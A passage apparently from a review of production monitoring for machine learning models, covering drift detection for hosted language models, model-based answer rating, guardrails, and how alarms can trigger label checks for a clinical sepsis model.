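Companies that build on language models find it harder to define a shift. A business that rents a model over the internet usually does not know what data the model was trained on, so it cannot compare its users' questions with that data. It can compare this month's questions with last month's, but it cannot tell from a new topic whether the answers got worse. There may also be no single correct answer to check against.

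The tools in the 2026 review therefore mostly check the answers, using a second language model to rate them for relevance, correctness or safety. They also record each step when the service searches documents or uses other programs. Limits on cost, delay and error rates work as they do for any other software. Some tools also have a guardrail, which blocks answers that break a rule.

There is less evidence that these monitors catch real problems than there is for monitors of older kinds of model. Of the 50 sources on generative AI, 46 were outside the academic literature and 33 were tool websites. One vendor advertises that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another reports having monitored over 10 billion predictions. These figures measure how widely the products are used, not how often their alarms are right. Ratings by language models are also unproven, because nobody has tested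 well how closely they agree with users and experts across different subjects and over time.

In the 2025 survey, participants said they often monitored generative systems by hand because they could not find suitable tools. One said that what counts as a good answer varies by field, so a general-purpose monitor was of little use. Another blamed poor answers on the outside provider's model, which a customer cannot inspect or repair.

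### When a simple alarm is enough

The 2022 criticism assumes that a person reads the alarm and wants to understand it. Sometimes the alarm goes instead to a program with only two options, such as continuing or asking for help, and a yes-or-no answer is enough.

Kore and colleagues recommend this use where labels are expensive. As in request-and-reverify, a test that needs no labels runs all the time, and a clinician checks the model on recent cases when it raises an alarm. If each check covers 50 patients, the monitor described above, with its 21 alarms a year, would require about 1,050 labels, while daily checks would require 18,250. Most of those 21 checks would find nothing wrong, but each would take only 50 labels. The hospital would still need some scheduled checks to catch changes in the labels alone, and checking 50 patients a month would add 600 labels a year.

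A good response to an alarm does little damage if the alarm is false or the cause is unexpected. Checking a sample is safe in this sense, but automatic retraining often isn't, because it assumes that the new data are correct. Naveed and colleagues note in the review that automatic responses usually carry out a fixed action whatever the cause. Switching off a sepsis model falls between checking a sample and automatic retraining in the damage it can do. Staff can turn the model back on within minutes, but until then they have to recognise sepsis without it.
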